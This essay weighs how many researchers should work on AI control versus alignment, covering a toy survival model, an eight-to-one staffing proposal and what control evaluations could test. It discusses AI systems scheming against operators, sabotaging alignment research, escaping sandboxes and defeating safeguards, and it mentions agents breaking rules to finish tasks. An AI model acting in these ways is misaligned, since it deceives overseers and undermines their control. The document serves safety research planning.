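A planner who can rank monitors, containment and audit still doesn't know how many teams should work on control. Xu argued in *Alignment researchers should think hard about switching to working on AI Control* that the field should move researchers between alignment and control until one more unit of research in either would reduce the chance of catastrophe by the same amount. Most people in this dispute seem to accept that principle. Xu's naive guess was that it would lead to a nearly even split.

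*The Case Against AI Control Research* (Wentworth, 2025) argues that control addresses only a small part of the danger. Control researchers focus on scheming, in which an AI intentionally and secretly works against the people who run it, and on the first AI systems powerful enough to transform the world. Wentworth thinks most of the risk comes from the much more powerful systems that follow. He sees the early systems' main job as helping people solve the alignment problems of the later ones, and he expects them to fail at this without any scheming.

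Wentworth calls the likely failure "slop", work that looks fine at first glance but is wrong. In his scenario, a laboratory asks an early AI how to align a superintelligence and gets back a plausible answer. Nobody can test the answer safely, the laboratory believes it, and the next system is catastrophic. Safeguards against scheming would not have helped. Wentworth says adding more generations of AI doesn't change the argument, since each generation has to solve the problem for the next.

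Shlegeris replied that this was a reasonable account of control's limits but a very unconvincing argument for giving control less than, say, 20% of safety research effort. He considers it robustly good to stop scheming AI systems from escaping or massively sabotaging research. He also counts getting useful research out of a scheming AI as part of control, although he acknowledged that researchers had mostly studied preventing concentrated catastrophes. In a later exchange, he added that slop is probably much harder to deal with if the AI is also scheming.

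He had not justified the 20% in detail, partly because that would require forecasting how powerful AI will develop. About eight months later, Wentworth wrote that the two had identified their main disagreement, over how likely early scheming is and how hard it would be to fix, but had never debated it. The incidents of 2026 have since made misbehaviour by AI agents much less hypothetical. They don't settle the disagreement, because an agent can break rules to finish a task without having any long-term plan against its operators.

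#### A toy model with numbers

One commenter on Wentworth's post applied invented numbers to his argument. In the example, humanity has to survive a 10% risk of catastrophe from early AI and then a 99% risk from superintelligence. Spending a billion dollars on control cuts the first risk to 5%, and spending a billion on alignment cuts the second to 98%.

*Chance of survival, from the commenter's invented figures; the last row follows from them*

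| Extra spending | First phase | Second phase | Both phases |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 1% | 0.90% |
| $1 billion on control | 95% | 1% | 0.95% |
| $1 billion on alignment | 90% | 2% | 1.80% |
| $1 billion on each | 95% | 2% | 1.90% |

The commenter concluded that both investments are very cost-effective, so the model is not really a case against control. This is true for someone who can fund both. For a planner with a fixed number of researchers, alignment is the better choice by a factor of 18, since in the same table it adds 0.9 percentage points and control adds 0.05.

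The factor of 18 depends on the second risk being 99%. The commenter assumed that a billion dollars buys the same improvement in either phase, which in these figures means roughly doubling the odds of survival. Doubling the odds helps far more when survival is unlikely. If the second risk were 50%, alignment spending would raise overall survival from 45% to 60% and control spending would raise it to 47.5%, so the gain from alignment would be six times as large.

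The model also assumes that control does not reduce risk in the second phase, which Shlegeris disputes. With the original figures, control would match alignment if it also cut the second-phase risk from 99% to about 98.1%, for instance by making early AI systems do honest alignment research. Most of the disagreement is therefore about whether control can produce that 0.9-point reduction.

#### The proposal of eight to one

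A later LessWrong post proposed having about eight people work on alignment for every one on control. Its author estimated that, of roughly 750 full-time staff at established technical safety groups, 40 worked on control and 180 on alignment. Including less established researchers, trainees and student groups raised the estimates to about 100 on control and 300 on alignment, out of 1,500. These estimates put the current ratio of alignment to control between 3 to 1 and 4.5 to 1. The author wanted to reach 8 to 1 by moving people into alignment from other areas such as interpretability, and did not propose shrinking control.

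The main argument is about a "control window", the range of capability in which an AI could take over without control research but can't with it. The author expects this window to be narrow because the safeguards have to work against an AI that is already very capable and is trying to defeat them. Alignment also gets harder as models improve, but the author expects its difficulty to grow more slowly because alignment researchers work on training methods and data rather than against an opponent.

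From this the author estimated that control work has about a quarter of the impact of alignment work, gave control a twofold boost for being neglected, and arrived at a staffing ratio of 8 to 1. These steps don't obviously lead to that figure. If returns grow with the logarithm of effort, as Cotton-Barratt suggests, the best ratio of staff equals the ratio of impact the two areas would have with equal staff. A fourfold advantage would then justify a ratio of about 4 to 1, which is close to the present one. The author also expects control to run out of good ideas about twice as fast, which might account for the difference.

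The proposals use different denominators, so they are easier to compare as numbers of people.

*Staff at established groups under each proposal, using the later post's estimates*

| Proposal | Control | Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Present split | 40 | 180 |
| Even split of those 220 people (Xu) | 110 | 110 |
| At least 20% of all 750 (Shlegeris) | 150 or more | Not specified |
| Eight to one, with control unchanged | 40 | 320 |

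Several critics wanted a larger share of researchers working on control than the post recommended. One would have put three or four times as many people on alignment as on control, partly because AI companies already have commercial reasons to work on near-term alignment. The author replied that the post's ratio of 8 to 1 included the laboratories' own staff, so if laboratories had a ratio of 16 to 1, an equally large group of outsiders should aim for about 5 to 1.

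Another critic thought the window opens earlier than the author assumed. An AI too weak to take over might still sabotage alignment research, so stopping it could make its successors safer. In a third exchange, the author doubted that progress is easier to measure in control, since a real adversary might behave quite differently from the testers' version. In another example of the second use of a metric, a critic replied that laboratories will be able to run control experiments in the actual setting when it matters, and that much of the work now should prepare for this.

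### What a control evaluation could settle

Control evaluations could test some of the premises in this dispute, but not the ones that matter most.

| Premise | Could a control evaluation test it? |
|---|---|
| Safeguards fail soon after models become dangerous | Partly, by repeating the evaluation on each new model |
| A scheming AI can still do useful research under control | Partly, with research tasks whose answers the evaluators know |
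| People will accept research that looks good but is wrong | Only if evaluators add honest but mistaken work to the test |
| Early AI systems will scheme | No, because the evaluation assumes that they do |
| Most of the risk comes from later, more powerful AI | No |
| Treating models as adversaries makes later models more hostile | No, this would need an experiment on training |

The first premise is the most promising. If evaluators measured the residual risk of the same safeguards against each new model, they could see how quickly it rises with capability. AISI's sandbox test is one such comparison, and a recent model succeeded far more often than earlier ones. This fits the idea of a narrow window, but the sharp rise came with the weakest sandbox, so it is poor evidence about how long the best safeguards would last. Evaluators would also need to improve the safeguards and see whether they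 can keep pace with capability.

Evaluators could also adapt the test to slop by giving auditors sound, sabotaged and honestly mistaken research and measuring how often they accept each. If auditors accepted mistaken work about as often as sabotaged work, research on auditing would help with both Wentworth's problem and Shlegeris's. That would be a reason to rank it higher than its effect on residual risk suggests. Shenoy and colleagues found that auditors often missed deliberate corruption, but did not set out to compare deliberate corruption with honest error.

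The fourth and fifth premises determine the answer in the toy model, and no number of control evaluations would change them. A planner can use evaluations to decide how to divide a control budget, while using judgement to decide how large the budget should be.

### Testing the method on the past

The objection would lose much of its force if earlier sensitivity results had predicted where later gains came from. A retrospective test could check this in five steps:

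1. Choose a design that evaluators tested a year or two ago, and rank its components using only what people knew at the time.
2. Put the later version of each component into the old design, one at a time and in combination.
3. Rerun the evaluation with the same model as before, and let the simulated adversary adapt to each change.
4. Divide each component's gain by the team-years that researchers spent on it.
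5. Compare the result with the original ranking and with what experts recommended at the time.

The second step needs results for combinations of changes because the credit each change gets depends on the order in which they are made. In the example design, the better monitor cuts R by 0.087 if it comes before the larger audit budget and by 0.079 if it comes after. Evaluators can average the two, which gives the monitor a credit of 0.083.

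The fourth step matters because funding that follows a ranking can make the ranking look correct. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a ranking put monitors first, and funders gave monitors ten team-years and audit two. Two years later, work on monitors has cut residual risk by 0.087 and work on audit by 0.054. These totals seem to confirm the ranking, but audit achieved 0.027 per team-year and monitors only 0.009. Even this comparison is somewhat biased against monitors, since the tenth team-year probably added less than the first. The cleanest evidence would come from years in which funders had seen no ranking.

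For the fifth step, the survey by O'Brien and colleagues could supply an expert view from early 2025, although only a handful of experts scored each area. A method that only matched the experts would still be useful if it took fewer resources or were easier to check, but it would not show that evaluations add anything to expert judgement.

One design would be weak evidence, because with three components a random guess picks the best one a third of the time. Suppose evaluators tested the method on 20 designs and required it to pick the best component in at least 11. Guessing would pass this test only about 4% of the time, while a method that was right 60% of the time would pass about 76% of the time. The designs would also have to be reasonably independent, so 20 designs from one laboratory that share the same monitor would be much weaker evidence.

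Roger's comment on Marks's post describes something close to a small version of this test. Marks and his colleagues had tried several auditing techniques themselves before giving them to people and AI agents who didn't know what was wrong with the model. As Roger understood it, the second round brought no big surprises about which techniques worked better, though he asked Marks to confirm this. If so, a quick early trial had predicted the later ranking. But that trial compared finished techniques on one model over a short period, which is much easier than predicting which research will produce useful results after years of work.

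There has been some demand for a broader review. *AI Control*, LessWrong's index of posts on the subject, lists a September 2025 request for resources on forecasting progress in AI safety or reviewing past progress. The request had received one comment.

Laboratories are best placed to run the test, because outsiders rarely have old versions of a company's safeguards. A planner without those old versions can start a forward-looking version of the test now. The one-page allocation record already contains a ranking, the expected gains and a review date. If the planner also keeps a working copy of today's design, evaluators can put next year's components into it and see which predictions were right.
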